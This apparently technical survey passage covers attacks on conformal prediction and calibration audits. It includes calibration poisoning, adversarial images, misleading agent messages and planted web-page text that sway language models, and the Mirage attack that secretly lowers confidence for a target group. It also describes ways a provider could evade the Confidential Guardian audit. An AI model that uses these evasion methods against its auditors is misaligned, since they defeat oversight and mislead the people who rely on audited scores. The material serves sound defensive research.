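With 22 parts and a 90% target, the rule keeps an answer only if it appears in the prediction sets from at least 18 parts. Adding, deleting or relabelling one case affects only one part, so an answer that appears in all 22 sets survives any four such changes. With five changes, the method can no longer guarantee that any answer stays.

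A test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, used 1,000 calibration images. Coverage was 90.2%, and the prediction sets contained 0.94 classes on average because some were empty. For over 93% of the sets, no combination of four changes to the calibration data could remove a class, and for over 87%, no combination of 15 changes could add one.

The proof that the vote preserves 90% coverage on clean data is doubtful. The 18-vote requirement comes from a binomial distribution, which treats the 22 sets as independent. But all 22 are for the same new case, and if that case is unusually hard, the correct answer tends to fall outside many of them at once. If each part has 49 cases and its sets cover exactly 90%, requiring 18 votes gives coverage of about 87%. The measured 90.2% suggests the shortfall can be small in practice, but a company should check it before promising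 90%.

Four changes among 1,000 cases could lower the average coverage of ordinary conformal prediction by only 0.4 percentage points, so the vote is mainly useful for protecting individual predictions. The vote also needs more data. With a 90% target, each part must have at least nine cases left after the attacker deletes some, so 22 equal parts need at least 286 cases to withstand four changes.

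Poisoned training data can lower average coverage only if the attacker knows the calibration cases and trains the model to do unusually well on them. Otherwise, calibration measures the poisoned model's errors and accounts for them. Poisoning can still change the prediction sets for individual inputs. To limit this, Scholten and Günnemann trained 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training data and used their votes as the score. The sets grew to an average of 3.18 classes, and only about 34% were guaranteed to keep all their classes after four changes to the training data.

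*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers participants who may report false scores during calibration and afterwards. Its guarantee holds whatever the dishonest participants report, but assumes the same participants are dishonest throughout.

### Altered inputs

An attacker can also alter the new input instead of the calibration data. Image classifiers are sensitive to tiny changes in many pixels at once, which a person may not notice. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) found in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that such changes quickly brought the coverage of ordinary prediction sets on CIFAR-10 close to zero.

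They construct larger sets with a stronger guarantee. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the set contains the true class for every altered version of the image within a chosen distance $r$. The method makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each. Without an attacker, a class would enter the set if at least 60% of the copies give it a probability above a cut-off, which the calibration cases determine. An alteration can lower this share only so far. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a share $p$ cannot fall below

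$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $p = 0.6$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$, this is 0.40. The method therefore admits every class that passes in at least 40% of the copies. If the true class would have been in the set for the original image, it is also in the set for the altered one.

This one number works for every image, whereas earlier methods had to compute a separate bound for each calibration or test case. The new method also needs only about 150 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image instead of 2,000. The best earlier method returned all 1,000 ImageNet classes when the target was 90%. Running a model 150 times per prediction still takes a lot of computation, and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) presents a version that uses a single noisy copy. None of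 these methods guarantees coverage if the attacker makes a change larger than $r$.

A simpler repair is to calibrate on images that the company has altered itself. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, did this on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 units per pixel, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They also trained some of the models on altered images. The target was 90%:

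| Change in training images | Coverage, test change of 2 | Coverage, test change of 8 | Coverage, test change of 14 | Average set size, test change of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

With ordinary training, the sets reach nearly 90% coverage only by listing eight of the ten classes. Training with changes of 12 units shrinks them to about one class, but coverage falls to 70.7% when the attacker makes a smaller change than expected. This contradicts Qian and Xing's theory, which predicts higher coverage under weaker attacks. The models may have learned to recognise the alterations themselves, which all came from the same one-step method. If so, a different kind of attack might also lower their coverage. Training with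 changes of 8 units looks safer, since coverage stayed between 89.9% and 91.7% at every attack strength tested.

### Changed context

A language model's scores can change even when the question stays the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated prediction sets on models that answered multiple-choice questions alone, then showed the models the same questions with messages in which other AI systems unanimously gave a wrong answer. The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on the ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA question sets. Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. It rose to about 94% when the other systems disagreed or were unanimously right.

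Suppose our patient has heart failure. The model alone gives heart failure 41%, for a score of 0.59. This is below the threshold of 0.62, so the set includes heart failure. Once the input includes several other systems' diagnoses of pneumonia, the model gives pneumonia 70% and heart failure 25%. The score for heart failure rises to 0.75, above the threshold, so the set contains only pneumonia. The doctor sees a smaller set than before, which looks like greater certainty.

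Hu and Su show that the loss of coverage depends only on how many true answers cross the threshold in each direction. If $s_0$ is the true answer's score when the model answers alone and $s_1$ its score after the messages, the loss is

$$\Pr[s_0 \leq q < s_1] - \Pr[s_1 \leq q < s_0].$$

In one of the three runs, 19.8% of true answers dropped out of the sets and 3.2% entered, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

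Coverage fell much more on questions the models were already unsure about. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and looked at the tenth of questions whose true answers were only just included in the sets. Coverage of those questions fell from 87.3% to 47.4%, while overall coverage was still 75.7%. They also showed wrong messages with only a tenth of the questions, chosen for low confidence. Coverage of those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

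This matters for systems that act on their own when the set contains one answer and otherwise ask a person. When the messages changed the averaged models' top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71.4%, so a bigger model is not necessarily safer. With a separate threshold for each model, overall coverage ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for Gemma, with Llama at 72% and Mistral at 74%.

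A standard correction for changed populations gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Here the questions are the same, so every weight is 1 and the correction has no effect. Treating the messages as part of the input would make the weights depend on how often each message occurs, which an attacker can change at will.

Calibrating on answers that the models gave after reading wrong messages was the only repair that restored coverage. Overall coverage returned to 90.0%, and coverage of the vulnerable tenth rose to 83.9%. But the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system acted alone on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% before anyone applied pressure. The company would also have to know in advance which cases will come with misleading messages.

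Ordinary confidence scores have the same weakness. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that choose actions on web pages. On clean pages, the expected calibration error was below 4% for all four configurations. With misleading text planted in the pages, the error ranged from 6.9% to 52.8%. One model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 36.8%, but its average confidence was still 83.4%.

### Why the proofs remain valid

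In all three situations, the company could have committed to its model, score function, error rate and calibration cases, and proved every step from the scores to the finished set. If somebody poisoned the calibration data before the commitment, the company has committed to poisoned data. If somebody altered the X-ray or put misleading messages in the prompt, the proof still correctly establishes which set the model produces for that input. The proof covers only the computation, so it cannot establish that the cases are exchangeable, which depends on where they came from.

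Commitments do help with some changes made after calibration. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight language models in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* and found that changing the temperature or quantization after calibration can make real coverage much lower than reported. If the company has committed to both settings, it cannot change them and still produce a valid proof. Committing to the whole prompt would also let an investigator find the misleading messages later, if the company kept the text.

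### Which monitoring would notice

An auditor who learns the true answers can run the sequential test described earlier, which would detect coverage of 74% after about 35 to 40 labelled cases. Attacking only the least certain tenth of cases leaves coverage at 86%, which the test would typically need several hundred cases, and sometimes thousands, to detect. The auditor should therefore also test low-confidence cases separately, and group them by the model's confidence without the suspicious context, because that context can make the model look confident.

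Labels often arrive late, so some monitors look for changes in the scores. *Betting on Moments* (2026) describes tests that rank each new score among the earlier ones and bet that the ranks are not evenly spread. As in the sequential test, a large gain is evidence that something has changed. The tests need no labels if they use a score such as the model's highest probability, but they may then miss errors made with normal confidence.

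These tests can also raise alarms when nobody has interfered. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) ran one on real forecasting data without any tampering and got an alarm in all 135 runs, compared with at most one in 60 runs on exchangeable artificial data. Real observations often depend on the ones just before them, so an alarm may correctly indicate that exchangeability fails and still be useless for finding an attacker. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) uses label-free signals only as an early warning and measures coverage with labels. An auditor could likewise use an alarm to decide when to pay for more diagnoses.

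Audited conformal prediction uses new labels to repair prediction sets as well as to check them. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) start with a small labelled sample from the population where the model is now used. They train a second model on part of the sample to predict whether the original model's top answer is right. They use the rest to calibrate new sets, either with probabilities adjusted by the second model or with extra requirements for cases it flags as unreliable.

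Both versions guarantee average coverage in the new population. For truly unreliable cases, the guarantee weakens as the second model makes more mistakes. Suppose 10% of patients belong to this group and the second model misclassifies 2% of all patients. With a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage for the unreliable group is 0.9 − 1.1 × 0.02/0.10, or 68%.

The method did better in practice than this bound might suggest. One experiment used a tumour classifier trained on images from one hospital, with images from another hospital making up 10% of cases. With 200 to 2,000 labelled images, ordinary conformal prediction reached its overall coverage target but covered too few of the unreliable cases. The audited versions covered more of them with prediction sets of similar size.

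The fresh sample still has to resemble the cases that come next. A hospital that starts receiving images from a new scanner can collect a few hundred diagnoses and recalibrate. But an attacker can wait until the hospital has finished collecting them before altering images, so an auditor should keep obtaining labels for randomly chosen new cases as long as the model is in use.

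## Confidence lowered on purpose inside the model, and the calibration audit that looks for it

The attackers in the previous section were outsiders who changed the data or the input. The company that trains a model can also lower the model's confidence directly, by choosing weights that make it unsure about a particular group. Rabanser and colleagues prove that adding neurons to a network can raise its logits by chosen non-negative amounts inside a selected region of inputs and leave them unchanged elsewhere. They also show how to lower confidence in practice and propose an audit to detect this.

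### Neurons that recognise a group

In the theorem, lower and upper bounds on chosen features, such as age or income, define the region. The proof constructs the extra neurons from a standard function, ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. Suppose our lender wants to target applicants aged 26 to 34. For an applicant aged $x$, the added neurons compute

$$u = \text{ReLU}(x-25) - \text{ReLU}(x-26), \qquad v = \text{ReLU}(35-x) - \text{ReLU}(34-x).$$

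For ages in whole years, $u$ is 1 from 26 up and 0 below, while $v$ is 1 up to 34 and 0 above. Another neuron computes ReLU$(u + v - 1)$, which is 1 only if both are 1. The network multiplies the result by 0.6 and adds it to the "defaults" logit. For a 30-year-old, $u$ and $v$ are both 5 − 4 = 1, so the logit rises by 0.6, which gives our applicant the same 76.9% as before. For a 40-year-old, $v$ is 0, so the logit doesn't change.

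Taken literally, the theorem slightly overstates what such neurons can do. Their output cannot jump from one value to another, so the added amount has to grow gradually near the edge of the region. In the example, it grows between ages 25 and 26 and shrinks between 34 and 35, where there are no whole-number ages. The lender can make these strips as narrow as it likes, so the gradual change makes no practical difference.

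A proof of inference cannot expose the extra neurons, because the lender can commit to the altered weights like any others. A proof of training would be stronger, because it would show that a standard training procedure produced the weights. In 2025 Rabanser and colleagues considered such proofs infeasible except for simple models. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes one for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The proof shows that the prover knows a dataset from which the training algorithm produces the committed model, so nobody edited the trees by hand. But the lender still chooses the dataset. If 94% of a group repay and the lender relabels a third of the repaid loans as defaults, a correctly run algorithm will estimate that about 63% repay. Rabanser and colleagues mention such data manipulation as an alternative to their attack, though they expect it to be harder to tune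 and more likely to reduce accuracy.

### Training a model to be unsure

Adding a fixed amount to a logit is a crude way to lower confidence. Adding 0.6 to the "defaults" logit changes the prediction for anyone in the group whose confidence in "repays" was below about 65%. It also makes the model more confident about group members it already expected to default. Finer control requires more neurons, so Rabanser and colleagues use training instead, in an attack they call Mirage:

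1. The company trains a normal model and calibrates it with temperature scaling.
2. It picks a target group, either with a rule about features or by collecting examples.
3. It continues training with two different losses. Outside the group, the usual loss rewards a high probability for the right answer. Inside the group, a second loss rewards probabilities close to a target that the company has chosen.

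With $C$ possible answers and a setting $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the target gives the true answer a probability of

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

and each wrong answer $(1-\varepsilon)/C$. In the paper's credit experiment, the model predicts whether a borrower will repay, so $C = 2$, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The target confidence is therefore 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6.

The second loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a borrower who repaid, it is zero if the model gives "repays" a probability of 60% and 0.33 if the model gives it 95%. The usual loss is instead higher at 60% (0.51) than at 95% (0.05).

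The model keeps its accuracy because the target always gives 60% to the correct answer. For group members who defaulted, the target is 60% for "defaults". If 94% of borrowers with identical files repay, the average loss is smallest when the model gives "repays" 58.8%. If only 55% of them repay, the best value is 51%. An ideally trained model would thus still predict the more common outcome, but with confidence between 50% and 60% for everyone in the group.

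The credit experiment targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. They made up 2.16% of the 9,000 test cases, or about 194 people. The model was right about 93.61% of them before the attack and 93.73% afterwards. A lender with our 80% threshold would send nearly all of them to review, even though the model is slightly more accurate for them than for borrowers in general.

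The company needs $\varepsilon$ to be above zero, because at zero the target is 50% for both answers and training no longer favors the right one. When Rabanser and colleagues tried zero, accuracy in the group fell to 51.3%. They conclude that an accuracy audit would easily detect this. However, overall accuracy fell only from 91.71% to 90.96%, so the auditor would probably have to measure the group's accuracy separately.

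Mirage also works on models that predict a number with a margin of error. The company trains these models to give wider margins for the target group.

### The audit, line by line

Rabanser and colleagues call their audit Confidential Guardian. The auditor and the lender both know the reference set, the number of bins $B$ and a tolerance $\alpha$, the largest acceptable gap between confidence and accuracy. The audit then runs as follows:

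1. The lender commits to its model.
2. For each reference case, the lender commits to the file and the true answer, and proves which probabilities the model gives. The largest probability is the confidence score, and the answer it belongs to is the prediction. The auditor sees neither.
3. The lender sets up three hidden lists with one entry per bin, all starting at zero. They will hold the number of cases, the sum of the confidence scores and the number of right predictions.
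4. For each case, the lender proves which bin the score belongs to, by multiplying it by $B$ and rounding down. With ten bins, a score of 0.63 goes into bin 6. The lender then updates that bin's three entries without revealing which bin it is.
5. For each bin, the lender proves whether $\alpha \times \text{cases} \geq |\text{right predictions} - \text{sum of scores}|$.
6. The lender reveals a single bit, which is 1 if every bin passed and 0 otherwise.

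Suppose a bin contains 577 cases, the scores sum to 346.2, and 412 predictions are right. The two totals differ by 65.8. A tolerance of 5 percentage points allows a difference of at most 0.05 × 577 ≈ 28.9, so the model fails. Comparing totals avoids division, which is awkward inside a proof.

If every bin passes, the ECE is at most $\alpha$, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. A comment in the published algorithm could mislead programmers because it describes step 5 as averaging the distance between each score and its outcome, which is a different quantity. A perfectly calibrated bin at 60% would have an average distance of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 and fail any reasonable tolerance.

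To stop the lender from changing a hidden number $x$ during the audit, the protocol gives it a tag

$$M = K + \Delta \cdot x,$$

where only the auditor knows $K$ and $\Delta$. To turn a 77 into an 82, the lender would have to add $5\Delta$ to the tag, which it can't do without guessing $\Delta$. The tags of two numbers add up to a valid tag for their sum, so totals are very cheap to verify. Calibration error consists mostly of totals, which makes it well suited to this kind of proof. The disadvantage is that only an auditor with the secret keys can check the result, so the lender cannot post the proof in a public log for everyone to verify.

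The auditor normally supplies the reference set. In a less demanding version, the lender uses its own hidden data, but the auditor must then trust that the data is representative. Either way, the lender should commit to its model before it knows the reference cases, because *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* shows that a provider that knows them in advance can build a model that passes the audit and still misbehaves on new cases.

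### Results on five datasets

Rabanser and colleagues tried the attack and the audit on five datasets:

- Gaussian: artificial points in three classes, with a small rectangle as the target.
- CIFAR-100: photographs in 20 broad classes, with willows as the target within the class of trees.
- UTKFace: faces sorted into 12 age brackets, with white men as the target.
- Credit: the loans described above.
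- Adult: predictions of whether someone earns more than $50,000, with married people in professional specialty jobs as the target.

The table gives accuracy and calibration before and after the attack, in percent or percentage points. The last column gives the resources the proof requires for each reference case.

| Dataset | Share targeted | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the group | ECE | Error in the targeted bin | Time and data per case |
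|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.31 | 97.62 → 97.58 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 3.27 → 9.10 | 37.21 | 0.033 s, 440.8 KB |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 83.98 → 83.92 | 91.98 → 92.15 | 6.62 → 18.21 | 58.45 | under 333 s, under 1.27 GB |
| UTKFace | 22.92 | 56.91 → 56.98 | 61.68 → 61.75 | 6.71 → 17.28 | 32.87 | 333 s, 1.27 GB |
| Credit | 2.16 | 91.71 → 91.78 | 93.61 → 93.73 | 0.94 → 2.92 | 11.35 | 0.42 s, 2.79 MB |
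| Adult | 8.39 | 85.02 → 84.93 | 76.32 → 76.25 | 1.09 → 2.34 | 9.16 | 0.73 s, 4.84 MB |

None of the five attacks changed overall accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed them all. The targeted bins were miscalibrated by 9 to 58 points.

Mirage is probably easier to detect from its rise in ECE than it has to be. Changing the scores of 1% of cases can raise the ECE by at most 2 points, since each case affects only the bin it leaves and the bin it enters. On CIFAR-100 the ECE rose by 11.6 points, so the extra training must also have affected many images that were not willows. On Credit, the group accounts for only about 0.7 points of a 2-point rise. An attacker who left everyone else's scores alone would be harder to detect from the ECE.

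The audit is practical for small models. Checking all 9,000 credit cases would take about an hour and 25 gigabytes of communication. Checking the 4,741 faces would take 18 days and 6 terabytes. Rabanser and colleagues ran both sides of the protocol on one laptop and partly estimated the figures for the image models. The faster proof systems described earlier should reduce these times considerably, and an auditor can also use a smaller reference set.

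### How a 34-point gap shrinks to 11

In the credit experiment, the model's predictions were correct for 94% of the targeted group, but its target confidence for them was 60%, a gap of 34 points. The audit found a gap of only 11 points in the bin containing this group, because the bin also included borrowers about whom the model really was unsure.

If those other borrowers were well calibrated and the whole group fell into one bin, the reported gap implies that there were about 383 of them:

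| Borrowers in the bin | Number | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted group | 194 | 60% | 182 | 94% | 34 |
| Everyone else | 383 | 60% | 230 | 60% | 0 |
| Whole bin | 577 | 60% | 412 | 71% | 11 |

The gap therefore depends on the width of the bins. Suppose the bin is ten points wide, the 383 others are spread evenly across it, and the group's scores are all very close to 60%. A bin two points wide would contain the group and only about 77 others, which would make the gap 24 points. With a bin twenty points wide, the gap would be 7 points.

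Narrow bins also make an honest lender more likely to fail the audit by chance. In a bin of 77 cases at 60% confidence, measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so a calibrated model would exceed a 5-point tolerance more than a third of the time. With 383 cases, the chance is about 5%.

The lender knows where the bins begin and end, so it could split the group across a boundary to make the gap look smaller. With half the group and 383 other borrowers in each bin, both gaps would be about 7 points instead of 11. To prevent this, the auditor could choose the boundaries at random after the lender has committed to its model. Measures without bins have other problems. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) considers one based on how much users could gain by adjusting the scores with any rule whose output changes gradually with the score, and proves that no finite number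 of cases is enough to audit it.

The tolerance is just as hard to choose. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might accept an ECE of 1 to 3 points, since even a properly calibrated model is never perfect. At 3 points, the attacked Credit and Adult models would both pass. At 1 point, the Adult model would fail even without the attack. Checking each bin catches the attack on Credit much better, because one bin was off by 11 points. But the CIFAR-100 and UTKFace models had an ECE of nearly 7 points before the attack, so at least one bin in each must have been off by that much. Both would fail a 5-point tolerance per bin without any tampering, even though the developers had used temperature scaling.

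A lender can also choose a milder attack. On Credit, raising the target confidence from 60% to 75% reduced the error in the bin from 11.4 to 7.3 points, and a target of 90% reduced it to 4.2. Rabanser and colleagues argue that milder attacks are less useful because the group's scores overlap more with everyone else's. That argument is weaker if the lender has a fixed threshold of 80%, because a target of 75% would still send most of the group to review.

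### Passing the audit after an attack

The audit can find the problem only if the reference set includes the targeted group. If half of the 194 people were missing, the gap in the bin would be about 7 points, and if nine-tenths were missing, it would be under 2. Rabanser and colleagues removed increasing shares of the group from four of their reference sets and found the attack harder to detect each time. Some underconfidence remained even when they removed the whole group, probably because the network also became less sure about similar people just outside it. An auditor shouldn't rely on underconfidence this slight, which could easily have an innocent cause.

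A lender could also pass the audit with a complete reference set by recalibrating the model after the attack. The experiments only tested calibration before it. With histogram binning, a standard method, the lender replaces every score in a bin with the bin's measured accuracy. All 577 borrowers in the table then get a score of 71%. The bin passes because about 71% of its predictions are right, but the targeted group still scores below 80% and goes to review. Rabanser explains in a 2025 thesis that calibration methods which preserve the order of the scores cannot correct a model that ranks cases wrongly. Here the attack moved 194 reliable predictions down among unreliable ones, and recalibration leaves them there. The result is similar to that of the lender who dropped the rent records and gave everyone the same calibrated score.

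An auditor who suspects the right group can still catch this by testing it separately. With 30 group members, the auditor could raise an alarm if the model is right about 26 or more. The chance of an alarm is about 4% if the score of 71% is accurate for the group, and 96% if the model is right about 94% of them. A random sample would need about 1,400 borrowers to include 30 from such a small group, so the auditor can test far fewer people by selecting group members deliberately.

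### Confidence raised on purpose

The same theorem shows that a company can also raise confidence by adding to the logit of the answer the model already prefers. The seller of a diagnostic model could do this for one group of patients. The audit compares absolute differences, so it looks for scores that are too high as well as too low.

When a model is accurate, a fixed tolerance is much worse at catching raised confidence than lowered confidence. If a model with two possible answers is right 94% of the time, a company can lower its confidence by up to 44 points without changing any predictions, but can raise it by only 6. Suppose the company states 98%. The 4-point gap passes a 5-point tolerance, but doctors who expect 2 errors in 100 diagnoses get 6. For scores near 100%, the auditor should therefore compare error rates instead of applying a fixed tolerance. In 500 such diagnoses, chance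 would be very unlikely to produce 30 errors instead of the expected 10.

Outsiders can raise or lower a model's confidence without changing the model. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in graph neural networks, which classify each member of a network partly by its connections. A bank might use one to find fraudulent accounts from the payments between them. An overconfidence attack changes a few connections to bring the probability of the predicted label as close to 1 as possible. An underconfidence attack narrows the gap between the two most likely labels. Both must keep the predicted label the same so that accuracy tests show nothing unusual.

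In one of their examples, a fraudster connects to highly trusted accounts, and the model becomes very confident that the fraudster is legitimate. In another, the fraudster connects to a mixture of honest and fraudulent accounts. The model still predicts fraud, but its confidence drops from 99% to 60%, which may be too low for the bank to act on automatically. In early tests, raising confidence was easier than lowering it, and the raised confidence often reached nearly 100%. Attempts to lower confidence often failed because changing a single connection could flip the label.

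Confidential Guardian would miss these attacks if the reference set contained only accounts that nobody had manipulated, because the model's weights are unchanged and its scores on those accounts may be perfectly calibrated.

### A calibration proof for mortgage applications

More recently, in *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) proved calibration error on a larger real dataset of 32,768 US mortgage applications from 2022. Their simple model had four inputs: income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. They divided the applications into 32 batches and proved the totals for each. Proving took about 14.7 seconds per batch, or about eight minutes in total, and checking all 32 proofs took 3.5 seconds. As intended, a proof made with one version of the model failed when checked against a retrained version.

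For each batch, their proofs reveal the number of applications, the number of correct predictions and the sum of the predicted probabilities in each of ten bins. An auditor can add these up, see which bin is wrong, and apply any tolerance afterwards. These totals also reveal more about the model and the data than a pass-or-fail result would. Uddin and colleagues calculate that ten pass-or-fail results per quarter leak at most 40 bits a year, but that limit does not cover the bin totals.

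The proved ECE was 33.36%, close to the 33.40% computed directly on the same applications. Either figure would fail any sensible audit, but the cause may be how the formula defines ECE. It compares correct predictions with "predicted probabilities", which might mean the probability of one fixed outcome rather than of whichever outcome the model predicts. If so, even a perfectly calibrated model would appear to be 80 percentage points off for applicants with a 10% probability of approval, since it predicts refusal for them and is right 90% of the time. A proof guarantees only that the prover calculated the stated formula correctly, so the auditor has to check the formula too.

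Uddin and colleagues also simulated how many cases a supervisor needs to detect a model that is only slightly over a limit. They set a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap in approval rates between two groups, and made the true gap 7 points. Their test detected the violation 13% of the time with 1,024 applications and 89% of the time with 32,768. Small calibration gaps in small groups are hard to detect for the same reason, and the number of people in the group may limit the auditor before computing time does.

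## When a passed audit holds for new cases

An audit measures a model on one set of cases, but users need to know how it will do on the next ones. If a lender's model is right about 940 of 1,000 past loans, its accuracy on those loans is 94%. Nobody can observe its accuracy on all applicants, so the auditor has to infer it from this sample. A dishonest lender can make this inference wrong even if every proof in the audit is valid.

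### Proofs of evaluation results

Outsiders usually cannot check the test results that companies publish for private models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes publishing proofs with the results. The provider runs its model on every case in a public dataset and proves each output. All the proofs contain the same hash of the weights, so anyone can confirm that a single model produced the outputs and then compute its accuracy. A user who later doubts an output can challenge the provider to prove that the model with this hash produced it. If the provider used another model for 1% of its outputs, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing the substitution.

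A competitor could use the published outputs to train a copy of the model, so the provider may prefer to prove only the overall result. But the individual outputs let an auditor check results the provider never meant to report. South and colleagues mention face recognition, where a model can be accurate overall but much less accurate for people who are not white men. If the outputs include confidence scores, an auditor could also check calibration within any group.

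In 2024, such a proof took 3.1 seconds for a small image classifier and 46 minutes for a language model with only 250,000 parameters. The newer systems described earlier are far faster. South and colleagues also acknowledge that a proved result is only as useful as the evaluation behind it, and faster proofs do not change that. If the test dataset is public, the provider can study every test case before it commits to a model.

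### Passing at 99% and scoring below 30%

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* shows that a model can pass an audit and still fail on new cases. In one experiment, a model built around known audit cases scored over 99% on them and under 30% on new cases from the same population. In fairness audits, models treated two groups almost identically on the audit data but almost as differently as possible elsewhere. The gap was smaller for a neural network trained on employment data, which was right on 88.8% of audit cases and 69.8% of others, but a 19-point difference would still mislead an auditor.

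The cryptography works correctly, since the committed model gets the audit cases right. A proof of training would not help, because the provider still chooses the training data. Common statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not detect the manipulation.

A provider can inflate its audit result by knowing only part of the audit set. Suppose it knows half of the cases and gets all of those right, but its model is right on only 60% of the rest. The audit then measures 80% accuracy. An auditor who suspects a leak could compare accuracy on the cases that may have leaked with accuracy on cases that certainly have not.

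The paper also reviews nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy, and finds six of them at least partly exposed. Whether three of the six are exposed depends on how people use them, because their descriptions allow public test data. In the other three, the provider supplies the data.

*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme that avoids the problem and predates the proofs by South and colleagues. The provider commits to its model, the customer commits to a hidden test set, and both put money in escrow. The customer then reveals the test set, and the provider must prove the promised accuracy or lose its deposit. The provider cannot fit its model to the test set because it commits to the model before seeing the cases.

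### Commit, sample, prove

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* turns this order of events into a general protocol:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws $n$ cases at random from the population and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes a stated test on these cases.

For accuracy, write $\ell$ for the model's error rate in the population and $\hat{\ell}$ for its error rate on the audit cases. If the auditor wants $\ell$ to be at most $t$, it accepts the model when $\hat{\ell}$ is at most $t + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a margin for chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits how often the sample misleads by that much:

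$$\Pr\bigl[\,|\hat{\ell} - \ell| \geq \delta\,\bigr] \leq 2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

The bound applies only if the provider chooses the model before seeing the audit cases, so the provider has to commit to the model before the cases are drawn.

The paper's main theorem covers any property that a random sample can test. Informally, suppose the test has probability at most $p_1$ of rejecting a model that has the property, and at most $p_2$ of accepting a model that clearly lacks it. If the commitment is binding and the proof system is sound, the whole protocol has almost the same error rates, even against a provider that cheats. For accuracy, a model clearly lacks the property if its true error rate is above $t + 2\delta$, and both $p_1$ and $p_2$ are at most $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$.

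With 10,000 cases and $\delta = 0.02$, the bound is $2e^{-8}$, or about 0.0007. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and accepts models that are wrong on up to 7% of the audit cases. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less will almost certainly pass, and one above 9% will almost certainly fail. Between 5% and 9%, a model may pass or fail. Halving the margin to one percentage point with the same bound would take 40,000 cases.

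Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it has to hold for every possible error rate. For the rates in this example, by an exact binomial calculation, about 2,000 cases are enough to keep the probability of each kind of mistake below 1 in 1,000.

The bound limits the chance that one bad model passes one audit. If a provider submits 100 bad models, each tested on new cases, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 6.5%. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts. If every commitment goes into a public log, users can also see how many models failed before one passed.

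### How many cases a calibration audit needs

The paper works out sample sizes for accuracy and for one measure of fairness. The same reasoning extends to calibration, though the paper does not make the following calculation. Suppose a model gives everyone in some group a confidence score of 60%, and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 30 points between confidence and accuracy. The auditor flags the model if the group's measured accuracy is more than 15 points away from 60%. To keep the chance of a mistake at 0.001, it needs

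$$2e^{-2n(0.15)^2} \leq 0.001, \quad \text{so} \quad n \geq \frac{\ln 2000}{0.045} \approx 170.$$

These 170 cases all have to come from the group. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample needs about 17,000 cases to include that many. The table uses the proving times from the audit by Rabanser and colleagues, 333 seconds per case for the face model and 0.42 seconds for the credit model:

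| How the auditor draws cases | Cases | Proving time, faces | Proving time, credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only from the group | 170 | 16 hours | 71 seconds |
| At random, group is 10% | 1,700 | 6.6 days | 12 minutes |
| At random, group is 1% | 17,000 | 65 days | 2 hours |

For the credit model, the obstacle is finding the true outcomes of 17,000 loans, not computing time, so faster proofs don't help. An exact calculation again lowers the requirement somewhat, to about 80 group members if the group's real accuracy is 90%. Smaller gaps are much harder to detect, because halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. By the same formula, a 10-point gap with a 5-point margin takes about 1,520 group members, or 152,000 random cases.

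Targeted sampling reduces the required sample size by a factor of 100 here, but only if the auditor knows which group to test. The auditor must also sample at random within the group, and should name the group only after the provider has committed. To estimate the model's overall accuracy from the same sample, the auditor must weight each group by its share of the population.

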